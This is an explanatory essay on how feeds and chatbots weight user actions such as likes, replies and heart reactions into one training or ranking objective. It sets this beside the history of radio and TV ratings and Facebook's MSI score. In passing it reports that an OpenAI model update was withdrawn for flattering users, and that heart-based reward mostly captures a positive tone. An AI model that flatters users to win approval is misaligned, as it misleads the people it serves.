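# Combining Different Behavioural Signals into One Objective for Training AI Systems

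## What does it mean to combine behavioural signals into one objective?

Social media feeds, video sites and AI chatbots all learn from what their users do. The companies behind them record actions such as a click, a like, a comment, a thumbs-up on an answer or a return visit the next day, and treat each as evidence of what the user values. Each recorded action is a *behavioural signal*. Any one signal is weak evidence, so designers usually combine several by giving each a weight and adding them up. The total is a *composite objective*, a single number that the designers then train or tune the system to raise.

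The first recommender systems, programs that pick which items a person sees, appeared in the mid-1990s and relied on asking people for ratings. As Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts, GroupLens, an early filter for the Usenet discussion forums, asked readers for a rating with a single keystroke, and Netflix later asked for stars. It was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to behaviour they could record without asking, such as clicks on headlines and purchases. Later systems added several actions together. For example, *Predicting User Engagement in Twitter with Collaborative Ranking* (2014) simply counted one point for a retweet and one for a favourite.

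The industry calls such a total "engagement". In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), a group of platform staff and academics, use the word for any action a user takes on an item. They distinguish it from retention, which is the user's choice to come to the platform.

### The signals

The social network X publishes code for its feed, and the accompanying description (X, 2026) lists fifteen user actions. Eleven are welcome: liking a post, replying, reposting, quoting, sharing, clicking, opening the author's profile, expanding a photo, watching a video, lingering on a post and following the author. The other four are marking a post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

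Chatbots have a shorter list. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe work on Meta's assistant and mention thumbs up and down, whether the user carries on the conversation, the tone of the user's next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. The signal they settled on was a heart emoji, the "Love Reaction", which a user can attach to an answer by pressing and holding it. (Thumbs data also went into the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for flattering its users.)

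The only thing these signals share is that a computer can log them. A like is binary, watch time is measured in seconds, and a return visit describes a person on a given day rather than a particular post or answer. The signals also occur at very different rates. Users give a heart to about 0.1% of the Meta assistant's messages, whereas everything that appears on a screen produces some viewing time, even if only a fraction of a second.

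Behavioural signals also arrive at different times. A click arrives within moments, but Han and colleagues counted a new user as retained only if that person was still active eight to fourteen days after the first day of use. By then the user may have read many answers, with no clear way to tell which of them led to the return. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder to model than a heart reaction.

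The hardest difference to pin down is what each signal means. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys likes the awards, the artist or the dress. Hearts on the Meta assistant cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly, so a heart may be closer to "goodbye" than to "good answer". Lingering is an even more doubtful signal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* credited Twitter for appearing to leave lingering out of an earlier version of the code, on the ground that people slow down for trashy content they would never choose to share.

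All of these signals are therefore *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for something the designer cares about but cannot measure directly. Early news recommenders took "the user clicked on the headline" to mean "the story was valuable to the user". Partnership on AI describes clickbait as a case where the user clicks on the headline but the story isn't valuable to them.

### The recipe

Most large feeds combine the signals in two steps. In the first, a model learns from past records to predict, for a given person and a given item, how probable each action is. In the second, a formula multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results:

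S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ might be the probability of a like and w₁ the weight on likes. The system computes S for every candidate item and shows the highest-scoring items first. An unwelcome action gets a negative weight, so a post the viewer would probably mute ranks lower.

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes a formula of this kind from leaked TikTok documents. It adds the probabilities of a like, a comment and a play to the expected playing time, which is an amount of time. X's code also adds probabilities and times together. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the version X released in August 2026, each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004 and a like had a weight of 0.5. By these weights, 125 predicted seconds of viewing count as much as a like that is certain to happen.

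A small invented case shows how much hangs on the weights. Suppose the model predicts that a certain viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B the chances are 5% and 3%. Let a like count for 1 and vary the weight on a comment:

| Weight on a comment | Score of post A | Score of post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 | A |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | A |
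| 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | tie |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | B |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | B |

Post A leads by five percentage points in likes and post B leads by two points in comments, so they tie when a comment is worth 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 likes. B ranks first when a comment is worth more than that. The viewer, the posts and the predictions are the same in every row.

Real systems fall on both sides of that line. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports one reading of X's August code in which a reply had a weight of 5, ten times the 0.5 given to a like, which would rank B first. *Bonsai* (2025), a design for personalised feeds, scores a post's popularity as its likes, plus three times its reposts, plus twice its replies. A reply is then worth only two likes, so A ranks first. Bonsai's formula uses counts of past actions instead of predicted probabilities, but this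 doesn't change the ranking. If a thousand viewers behaved as predicted, post A would get 100 likes and 10 replies, worth 120 points, and post B would get 50 likes and 30 replies, worth 110.

More data would make the four percentages in the example more precise, but it would not show how many likes a comment is worth. The log records only that likes and comments happened, and the weight is a judgement about what they are good for. Companies do try to find the weights that bring the most people back to the platform, but Cunningham and colleagues report that this is a hard statistical problem with no agreed method. Even a perfect estimate would depend on an earlier decision to increase return visits. In practice, Milli and colleagues write, employees choose the weights using experiments, user surveys and their own judgement, as when Facebook's staff made each new emoji reaction worth five likes.

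A ranking depends only on the ratios between weights, since doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged. The ratio of two weights is an *exchange rate* that fixes how much of one signal makes up for a loss of the other. If a designer raises one weight but another rises proportionally faster, the first still counts for less relative to the second. Mick, a user who follows X's public code, reports in the December 2026 thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, while the weight on a like went from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore grew by 29% in absolute terms but shrank from about 86 likes to about 79. It did grow relative to a copied link, whose weight stayed at 20.

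These figures are weights on predictions of what a viewer will do, not on actions users have already taken. X's code gives a report a weight of −234, which some people took to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the formula multiplies the weight by the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, and reports are far rarer than likes. If that probability is one in ten thousand, the term lowers the score by 0.0234, which a 4.7% chance of a like would offset.

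The sum is also only the core of a full ranking algorithm, which Cunningham and colleagues say often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. In the August code, X multiplied the score of a second post from the same author by 0.625 and the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75.

### From ranking posts to training a chatbot

A feed can use the combined score to choose among existing posts, but a chatbot writes new answers, so its developers have to use the score earlier, while training the model. This requires two more components and a way to check the result on real people.

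Engineers train a *reward model* to predict a judgement or a user action, so that its output can serve as a score. Han and colleagues assembled a million answers from the Meta assistant, each with the preceding conversation and a label for whether the user had left a heart. They trained a fairly small language model on these examples to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart. Hearts were so scarce that the team raised their share of the examples to 10%. This gives the model more to learn from, but it also pushes the model's raw output well above the true rate unless someone corrects for it. The project used two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on paid annotators' judgements.

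*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which the system acts, receives a number called the reward, and is adjusted to make high-reward actions more likely. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes the same loop for dialogue systems that learn from users' numerical feedback. In Meta's version, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure adjusted the chatbot towards the selected answer, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The team gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights set how much each of the three tasks counted in training, and no answer received a weighted total of all three rewards. This method still trades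 hearts against helpfulness, but the trade-off is harder to see than in a feed's formula.

An *A/B test* is a randomised experiment on live users. The company splits people into groups at random, gives each group a different version of the product, and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups was probably caused by the version. Han and colleagues compared their three chatbots in this way, with at least a million prompts for each, and measured how often users left a heart. An A/B test gives one difference per signal. If a new version brings more comments and fewer likes, the test measures the size of both changes but doesn't show whether the trade was a good one, which is the same problem as with posts A and B.

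### Why designers want a single number

If post A has more likes and post B has more comments, a feed must weigh likes against comments to decide which post goes at the top of the screen. Training also requires a single ranking, because the procedure must order four candidate answers to prefer one of them, and a separate list of scores for each answer does not provide that order. After training, a manager must consider the signals together to decide whether to release the new version.

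Adding signals together is one of several ways to rank items. Bonsai converts popularity into a rank, then combines it with ranks for qualities such as relevance, using weights the user sets. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) argue in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a weighted sum cannot capture what a combination of actions reveals, because each action adds the same amount whatever else the user did. They instead use a statistical model to estimate from Twitter data how strongly each pattern of behaviour suggests that the user valued a tweet. Simple weighted sums are still widespread. Milli, Pierson and Garg say this is because designers can understand and adjust the weights, and because people may be better than automated methods at allowing for creators who try to game the score.

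A release decision needs a combined score least, because a company can set a minimum for each measure and reject any version that fails one. Han and colleagues recommend something similar. Across ten earlier versions of the Meta assistant, the average score from their heart model had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of hearts, so they propose using it as a gate for releases. They would keep separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because the heart score alone mostly captures a positive tone. Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly on hearts, so the correlation may not hold for versions that are trained on them.

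Ranking, training and release decisions thus all combine signals into one score, and people often discuss them as one thing. They differ in what they score and in how easily anyone can undo a mistake. In ranking, the score applies to one item for one viewer, and changing a signal's weight changes the next feed. In training, the signal weights shape the model itself, so changing them requires another training run, which in Meta's case took one to two days on 256 high-end chips. A release decision compares whole versions by their average effect on large groups of people.

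Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four meanings of a sentence such as "platforms maximise clicks". Clicks may be a term in the ranking formula. They may be a measure that a team checks in a one- or two-week experiment before a launch, or one that it must improve over six to twelve months relative to users who never received the new features. Or they may be a headline goal for the whole company, although that goal is more often daily users or revenue. These objectives can conflict even when they use the same measure. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group, so a launch rule based on watch time at three weeks would have rejected the change.

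## What did a century of audience measurement learn about turning behaviour into a number?

A feed or a chatbot starts from a log of what its users did, but early radio had no such record. Listeners didn't buy tickets or pick up copies from a newsstand, so sponsors in the 1920s had little idea how many people heard their programmes. The networks counted fan letters, and NBC received a million in 1929. *Audience Ratings* (Beville, 1988) describes how a few private firms built a business on estimating audience size. Beville joined NBC as a statistician in the month of the first ratings survey and writes from a broadcaster's point of view.

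These firms sold *ratings*. A rating is the percentage of all homes with a radio, or later a television, that tuned to a programme. The firms counted in different ways, so when the industry changed instruments, some programmes' ratings rose and others fell, even if nobody had listened any differently.

### Yesterday's listening or this minute's

Archibald Crossley, a market researcher, started the first regular audience measurement service in March 1930 with the backing of the national advertisers' association. Interviewers telephoned homes in 50 cities and asked what the household had heard in the previous 24 hours. One call covered a whole day's listening, which kept the cost down. The method also suited the advertisers. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Cooperative Analysis of Broadcasting*, many of them thought being remembered was the best sign that advertising had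 worked.

C. E. Hooper and a partner set up a rival service in 1934. Magazine publishers, who were competing with radio for advertising, paid for it because they believed Crossley's figures overstated radio's audience. Hooper's interviewers asked whether the radio was on at that moment and, if so, what was playing. The trade called this the "coincidental" method. Hooper's first ratings were well below Crossley's for most programmes.

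Hooper later hired a psychologist to explain why the two services disagreed. Chappell (1941), in *Variables Causing Inconsistencies Between Radio Program Audience-Ratings*, found two main causes. The first was that Hooper divided the number of listening homes by all the homes dialled, while Crossley's service left out homes where nobody answered. Suppose interviewers dial ten homes in winter, of which two are listening and two are empty. Hooper's rating is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, and Crossley's is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. In summer three of the ten are empty, so Crossley's rating rises to 2 ÷ 7, or 28.6%, although the same two homes are listening.

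The second cause was that people remembered some programmes better than others, even though by 1941 Crossley's service asked only about the previous two hours. The table gives Chappell's figures for evening programmes that both services rated.

| Programmes | Recall rating compared with coincidental rating |
|---|---|
| 46 programmes, January and February | 9.2% higher |
| The same 46, July and August | 31.3% higher |
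| On the air for over two years | 12.4% higher |
| On the air for under a year | 4.7% lower |
| One hour long | 34.2% higher |
| A quarter of an hour long | 11.9% lower |
| Variety shows | 18.1% higher |
| News | 21.1% lower |

A sponsor with a long-running variety hour did better under Crossley, and one with a new quarter-hour of news did better under Hooper. Some of these groups are tiny, with only seven hour-long programmes, five quarter-hour ones and five news programmes. The comparison by type also didn't hold length or age constant, so part of the penalty on news may be a penalty on short or new programmes. Hooper also paid for the study. The seasonal result is the most reliable, because it compares the same programmes across seasons and matches the effect expected from empty homes.

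Part of the bonus for long programmes had nothing to do with memory. Hooper's calls fell at different moments of a broadcast, so the result was the average number of homes listening at any one minute. Crossley's service counted every home that remembered hearing any of the programme. If 10% of homes listen to a full hour, both methods give 10. If 20% of homes listen to half of it, the total is 20 but the average is still 10:

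average rating = percentage of homes that tune in × average fraction of the programme they hear

The average rating, which became the industry's standard, combines how many homes listen and for how long into one number. It always counts one home listening for an hour the same as two homes listening for half an hour. This suits an advertiser who wants to know how many homes will hear one commercial at a random point in the show, but it is much less useful to one who wants to reach as many different homes as possible.

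The distinction also exposed a flaw in recall. The number of homes that hear any part of a programme can't be smaller than the average number listening. Yet Darrell Lucas, a professor at New York University, pointed out in 1942 that Crossley's ratings for less popular shows were below Hooper's, so respondents must have been forgetting those shows. Crossley's service, by then a cooperative run by advertisers and their agencies, switched to Hooper's method in 1944, but Hooper's ratings still came out about 20% higher on average. Hans Zeisel, an advertising researcher, traced the gap to small differences in procedure. For example, Hooper's interviewers let the telephone ring six times and the cooperative's only four, so the cooperative counted a home that would have answered on the fifth ring as empty, even if someone there was listening. The cooperative closed in 1946.

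Some broadcasters never liked the average. Newspapers owned many of the first television stations and were used to selling advertising on circulation, which counts every copy sold, however little of it the buyer reads. In the early 1950s a group of them sponsored a pilot project for a similar television figure, counting everyone who tuned in over a period. Beville reports that the results were unpromising and that advertising agencies preferred the average, which measured what they were buying more precisely.

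### Sets and people

The Audimeter recorded radio listening without an interviewer. Robert Elder and Louis Woodruff, two professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built it with a motor that drew waxed tape past a stylus. Turning the radio's dial moved the stylus sideways, so the scratch on the tape showed which station the set was tuned to and when. Arthur Nielsen, a market researcher with an engineering degree, bought the invention in 1936 and spent years making it survive power cuts. His service opened in 1942 with 800 homes, and by 1949 it covered areas with 97% of American homes.

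The Audimeter probably most helped programmes with listeners outside the big cities. Hooper telephoned homes in 36 cities, and by the late 1940s 34 of them had a television station. People who bought a television listened to much less radio, so Hooper's figures increasingly understated the national radio audience. CBS cancelled its Hooper subscription and relied on Nielsen, who bought Hooper's national service in 1950 for a reported $500,000 to $750,000. The next year Nielsen raised CBS's fee from $56,000 to $100,000, partly to pay for a larger sample.

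But the Audimeter measured sets, not listeners, so a radio playing in an empty kitchen counted as much as one with a family around it. Elder had also wanted to compare what regular listeners and non-listeners bought, to find out whether the advertising worked. Nielsen tried this and found that reliable figures on products that households used little of would need samples too large to afford. Tuning had been a means of studying sales, but it became what the industry bought and sold. Elder later said that he wasn't very happy about his part in it.

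To learn who was watching, firms asked households to keep a diary of their viewing, by quarter-hour, for a week. James Seiler, a former NBC researcher, built a business on diaries from 1949. An early survey in Washington placed 455 diaries and got 364 usable ones back. Diaries were cheap and could record each viewer's age and sex, but they relied on people to write down what they watched. *Adjusting Diary Ratings for Misreporting* (1987) reports that diary homes under-reported viewing overall compared with metered homes in the same city, but over-reported it for some stations and times. In cities with meters, the ratings firms scaled the diary figures to match, but they made no correction elsewhere, so identical audiences could get different ratings in different cities.

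Hooper had tried a similar repair for radio in 1948. His firm had coincidental ratings for 94 cities and diaries from the whole country, and it combined them like this:

national rating = national diary rating × (city coincidental rating ÷ city diary rating)

If a programme scored 12 by telephone and 15 by diary in the cities, and 10 by diary nationally, its published rating would be 8 (10 × 12/15). The formula assumes that farmers misreport their listening in the same proportion as city dwellers, an assumption nobody had checked.

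Meters could also shift money between stations. Seiler's old company, by then called Arbitron, began selling a new generation of local television meters in 1976. The established network stations resisted the meters because they stood to benefit less from them than independent stations did.

### The people meter

By the 1980s Nielsen's national television ratings came from two panels. Meters showed which sets were on, and a separate diary panel showed how many people were watching each one. In September 1987 Nielsen replaced both with the people meter, a box with a button for each member of the household to press when they began to watch. Nielsen made the change under pressure from AGB, a British firm that had announced a people meter service for the United States in 1983.

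Nielsen ran its old ratings system and the new people meter side by side in the 1986–87 season, so the differences between their figures mostly reflect the method of measurement. CBS officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Eyes Focus on ‘People Meter’ as It Gauges TV Viewing* said the people meter put CBS's prime-time audience 7% lower than the old system did, NBC's 1% lower and ABC's 3% higher. One prime-time rating point was worth more than $90 million in advertising over a season. Big hits tended to rate lower on the people meter, with *The A-Team* down 12%, perhaps because people filling in the old system's diaries remembered to list famous shows. The Saturday morning children's audience was also 12% smaller, and researchers assumed that the children were watching but hadn't pressed the button.

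In the first full season on people meters, viewing of the three networks together fell by a reported 9%, but that figure compared people meters with the old method. The Los Angeles Times' *NBC Disputes People-Meter Figures on Network Viewing* gives a fairer comparison with the previous year's people meters, which shows a fall of 7%. On those figures, most of the loss was real. NBC argued that the fall was only 3%, using its own count from local markets in November and February. But the newspaper reported that the same count had CBS down 9% and the other two networks down 6% each, which can't average 3%. The audience was clearly moving. Cable's advertising revenue rose 19% in 1987, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cable television matches muscle with the networks*.

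Two people-meter services could also produce different ratings for the same network. In the autumn of 1987, AGB rated CBS 0.9 points higher than Nielsen did and ABC 0.8 points lower, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *NBC Takes First in New Rating System; CBS, ABC Cry Foul*. At $90 million a point, the difference for CBS would have been worth about $80 million if it had lasted all season.

To find out which system was closer to the truth, the networks and Nielsen paid for a large telephone survey in 1986 that asked people what they were watching at that moment. Hooper's old method had become the benchmark. Beville gives these results for weekday daytime television:

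| How viewers were counted | Estimated viewers | Difference from benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone benchmark | 27.1 million | |
| Set meters plus diaries | 29.7 million | 9.6% higher |
| People meters alone | 24.3 million | 10.3% lower |
| Set meters for homes, people meters for viewers in each home | 27.0 million | 0.4% lower |

The most accurate total came from combining set meters, which overcounted the homes watching, with people meters, which undercounted the viewers in each home. The two errors roughly cancelled. In the evening, people meters alone came within 2% of the right number of viewers, with offsetting errors of 3.4 percentage points too many homes and 0.14 too few viewers per home. A composite can therefore be accurate while its parts are wrong, but only as long as the errors stay in proportion. Nielsen was already planning gifts to get children to press their buttons,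 which could have reduced the undercount and upset that balance. Nielsen chose the people meter alone, which was cheaper to run and measured both homes and viewers with one sample.

### Streaming and the order of the chart

The average rating worked well when everyone saw a programme at the same time, but video recorders let people watch later. Nielsen's meters could detect recording but not playback, so the industry agreed to count a recorded programme as watched. In late 1986 this added 5.8% to the ratings of daytime dramas and 2.1% to those of regular prime-time shows.

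Streaming services can log every second of playback, but they still have to decide what to count. Netflix at first reported how many households had watched at least 70% of a film or of one episode of a series. In January 2020 it told shareholders that it would count any household that had watched for at least two minutes, which raised the reported audience for its nature series *Our Planet* from 33 million households to 45 million. It switched to total hours viewed in 2021 and to "views", which are hours viewed divided by running time, in 2023.

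Dividing by running time changes the order of the chart. Suppose that subscribers watch 100 million hours of a ten-hour series and 30 million hours of a two-hour film:

| Title | Hours viewed | Running time | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 100 million | 10 hours | 10 million |
| Film | 30 million | 2 hours | 15 million |

The series ranks well ahead of the film by hours viewed but behind it by views. The new figure is the average rating without a broadcast schedule, since a broadcast's average audience can also be calculated by dividing total viewing time by programme length. Like the average rating, it doesn't show how many people watched to the end. Fifteen million views of the film could mean that 15 million people finished it or that 30 million stopped halfway.

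It also implicitly counts an hour spent on the film as five times an hour spent on the series, because the first adds half a view and the second adds a tenth. A subscriber who watches five episodes of the series therefore counts for half as much as one who watches the whole film. That may be right for measuring how many people a title satisfied, but five evenings with a series may well do more to keep someone subscribing than one evening with a film.

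### Keeping size and liking apart

None of these figures measure whether people enjoyed the programme. The BBC has measured that separately since the 1940s. For decades it estimated audience size from daily interviews, about 2,500 by Beville's account, until it joined the commercial broadcasters' measurement system in 1981. It also asked panels of listeners and viewers for their opinions of the programmes. In the modern version of this *appreciation index*, panel members mark each programme out of ten, and the BBC multiplies the average by ten to give a score out of 100.

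Suppose a quiz show has five million viewers and a score of 75, while a documentary about bees has half a million and a score of 90. Multiplying size by score would put the quiz far ahead, and averaging their ranks on the two measures would give a tie. The BBC reports the two figures side by side, so it does not have to decide in advance how much one should count against the other. A commissioning editor still has to decide which programme to keep, but the separate figures make it obvious that this is a judgement. The editor also has to allow for who is answering, because people who already like bees are more likely to choose the documentary and therefore to give it a high mark.

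A licence fee pays for most of the BBC's work in Britain, so the BBC has a reason to care how much audiences appreciate its programmes even when nobody is buying that information. American attempts to sell such measures mostly failed. The most promising, Television Audience Assessment, failed in 1986. That left one long-running service, TVQ, which scored how well people liked programmes and performers. Beville thought buyers judged such information either irrelevant to the commercials they were placing or not worth the cost.

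Advertisers returned to the idea in the mid-2000s, as audiences scattered across channels and websites and digital recorders let viewers skip commercials. In 2006 the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, proposed defining "engagement" as turning on a prospect to a brand idea, with help from the surrounding context. This definition describes a state of mind but gives no way to measure it, so different firms could use the word for attention, memory, liking or time spent. In 2007 buyers and sellers of American television advertising began to trade on a narrower measure, the average audience for the commercials themselves, including playback within three days. This measured exposure better but didn't measure engagement.

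### Numbers in the newsroom

News websites had the opposite problem to early radio, because their software recorded almost everything. For *The Traffic Factories* (2015), Caitlin Petre interviewed staff at Chartbeat, which sells live traffic data to newsrooms, and at two of its customers, Gawker Media and The New York Times. Petre also observed work at Chartbeat and Gawker, but not at the Times. Gawker, a network of blogs, displayed its most-read stories on a large screen, ranked its writers by traffic and paid bonuses based on each site's number of visitors. The Times limited reporters' access to such figures, and its editors seemed to use them mainly to support decisions they had already made.

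The two newsrooms bought the same company's product but got very different results. How managers use a number therefore matters as much as how it is built. However, Petre found that journalists often became fixated on a ranking on the wall even when their managers also judged them on other things. At Gawker, some writers found the figures stressful but also turned to them for reassurance when readers were abusive, and most didn't feel that traffic targets limited their editorial freedom.

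By then many in the trade had decided that the problem was the choice of metric. They thought that page views encouraged celebrity slide shows and that time spent on a page would encourage good journalism. Petre doubted that better metrics would be enough, because some of journalism's aims, such as its social mission, are hard to measure at all.

### Whose audience is it?

Ien Ang, a media scholar, made a more basic criticism in *Desperately Seeking the Audience* (1991). Ang argued that broadcasters and ratings firms construct "the television audience" because they need an object they can know, plan for and sell. People cook, argue or fall asleep in front of a television, or leave it on for a pet, and a rating turns all of this into identical units of watching. Ang saw the search for ever more precise meters as a response to viewers who kept behaving in ways that did not fit the categories.

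The history supports Ang on the definition of an audience, because no fact about listeners could settle whether a home that heard half a programme was one listener or half of one. But once the industry had chosen a definition, how well each instrument met it was a matter of fact. The 1986 telephone survey could therefore show that people meters were missing children, and the 10% error in daytime was a real error even though the industry had constructed the definition of what to count.

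Philip Napoli argued in *Audience Evolution* (2011) that the industry is slow to adopt new measures, even when the technology is ready, because a new measure redistributes money. Broadcasters, advertisers and measurement firms therefore negotiate over it, and those who benefit from the old one resist. CBS's complaints about the people meter fit this account, as do the complaints when Nielsen introduced people meters in local markets in 2004. ABC fits it less well. It gained 3% in the trial season, yet the Los Angeles Times' *No Surprises* reported in 1987 that ABC, like CBS, hadn't signed a new contract with Nielsen. Cable networks and independent stations were also unhappy with the trial results. Some of the resistance probably came from doubt about the data, for which there were good grounds.

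Broadcasters answered all such criticism on practical grounds, saying that a market can work with an imperfect audience figure if buyers and sellers agree to trade on it. The media trade calls such a figure a *currency*. American networks sold much of their advertising months ahead and guaranteed the size of the audience, with free extra commercials if a programme fell short. Both sides of such a contract have to accept the same number. Beville therefore calls a ratings firm an "impartial umpire", and thought agencies would distrust figures from a service that broadcasters controlled. William Rubens, NBC's head of research, added that advertisers compare programmes with one another, so a meter that lowered every rating shouldn't change what they bought.

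Rubens's argument is sound if an instrument is wrong by the same proportion for everyone, but the errors in recall calls and people meters were uneven. Chappell found errors that favoured old variety shows over new programmes, and the people meter moved the ratings of CBS and ABC in opposite directions. The case for a single currency still holds, because the parties could at least see one set of errors and bargain over them. With two sets of ratings, each seller could quote whichever favoured it. AGB's service closed in 1988 after its parent company merged with another research firm, as Electronic Media (1988) reported, and national television went back to one supplier.

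### How far the comparison with AI training goes

The designer of a composite objective for a feed or a chatbot makes many of the same choices as Crossley and Hooper did. The designer decides whether a brief visit counts, what to divide by and how much extra time makes up for fewer people. Each decision can reorder the results even when behaviour stays the same. Netflix's four definitions in about four years suggest that even complete logs don't settle these choices.

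Audience ratings are a weaker comparison for AI training when it comes to who has to accept the number. Broadcasters paid 80 to 90% of the cost of American ratings and wanted them high, but the figures were useless unless advertisers, who wanted to pay less for airtime, accepted them too. Outside auditors have also checked the ratings firms since the congressional hearings of 1963. Meta's engineers didn't need the agreement of anyone with an opposing interest when they chose how much heart reactions should count in training their assistant.

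The history of audience measurement is weakest as a guide to what happens after a rating is produced. People did chase ratings, but they had to decide how to respond. In 1946 Bing Crosby won the right to record his radio show in advance, on condition that he would go back to live broadcasts if his Hooper rating fell below 12. The rating started at 24 and fell to 12.2, and the producers had to notice the drop, think of a remedy and hurriedly book bigger guest stars. Ratings could also arrive slowly. In the 1950s a network could wait until 1 November for Nielsen's rating of a programme broadcast on 15 September. People could also question the ratings. When the people meter showed a 12% drop in the Saturday morning audience, researchers who knew something about children guessed that the children weren't pressing the buttons. Meta's training procedure turned scores into changes to the model automatically,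 without anyone checking whether the scores were right.

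## How have social media feeds weighted user actions, and what followed?

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score, or MSI, is the best-documented composite objective in social media. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to the American securities regulator and Congress, and a group of news organisations obtained copies. The documents cover the weights, the staff's arguments over them and the company's research into their effects.

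### Facebook's points

During 2017, people commented on, liked and reshared Facebook posts less and less, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour exchanges with friends and family over passively watched video (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*). He cited research on well-being and predicted that people would spend less time on the site, while the company kept its worry about falling engagement internal.

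The team had little more than a month to choose the weights. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, it surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also studied experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and used them to predict how much more their authors would post. The weight on a comment therefore partly reflected how well comments kept people posting. These were the points for the first half of 2018:

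| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for an RSVP, but the two accounts otherwise agree. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's comment of five different words thus earned 9 points, whether it was an insult or a compliment. That was as much as nine likes from friends, if friends' likes counted in full.

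The multipliers matched the survey, in which people cared more about who interacted with them than about how. The points for resharing matched it less well, because a bare reshare counted as much as five likes even though many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared. They saw resharing as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

The new score did much of what the company wanted. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users in tests. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, while Metz cites an internal note that time spent looking at the News Feed rose. Both could be true, because the feed is only part of the platform.

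But the same weights didn't suit every country. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that raising MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

### What staff feared and what they found

The first warning was about emoji reactions, each of which Facebook had counted as five likes since 2017. In a message reproduced by Nieman Lab (2021), a staff member asked whether this would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable posts. Merrill and Oremus (2021) add in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that the staff member also feared more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied that it was possible.

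In the summer of 2018, Facebook's repeated surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were doing best. One of them, a list of things white people say, drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race.

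Peretti had a stake in this, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This doesn't show that the new weights were responsible, because angry arguments may have drawn clicks under the old formula too.

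Better evidence on the weights came from political parties. In an April 2019 report, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. The parties had an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own tone, but they described in some detail the same mechanism that staff had worried about.

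Facebook's data scientists concluded that weighting reshared material heavily gave angry voices more reach. They focused on a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it further after it was reshared. In early tests on political and health posts, reducing this term reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

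The team then proposed extending the change to other subjects. Zuckerberg was open to testing this but, according to the employee who presented the plan, would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", which meant judging the change by the objective it was supposed to correct.

A Facebook spokesman responded to the Wall Street Journal's reporting by saying that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Facebook's researchers had made a much narrower claim, about which posts did well on the platform. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of ranking, addressed this more directly, saying that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. A spokeswoman told CNN that the company had tested three versions of the MSI score on users before launch, and that MSI was not a "sea change"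 because likes, comments and shares already counted.

### Scores with no ceiling

When Facebook's systems judged that a post was probably harmful, the team meant to limit the damage could cut the post's score in half. Merrill and Oremus report that an average post scored a few hundred, but that in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Halving a score that high would still leave the post far above the average.

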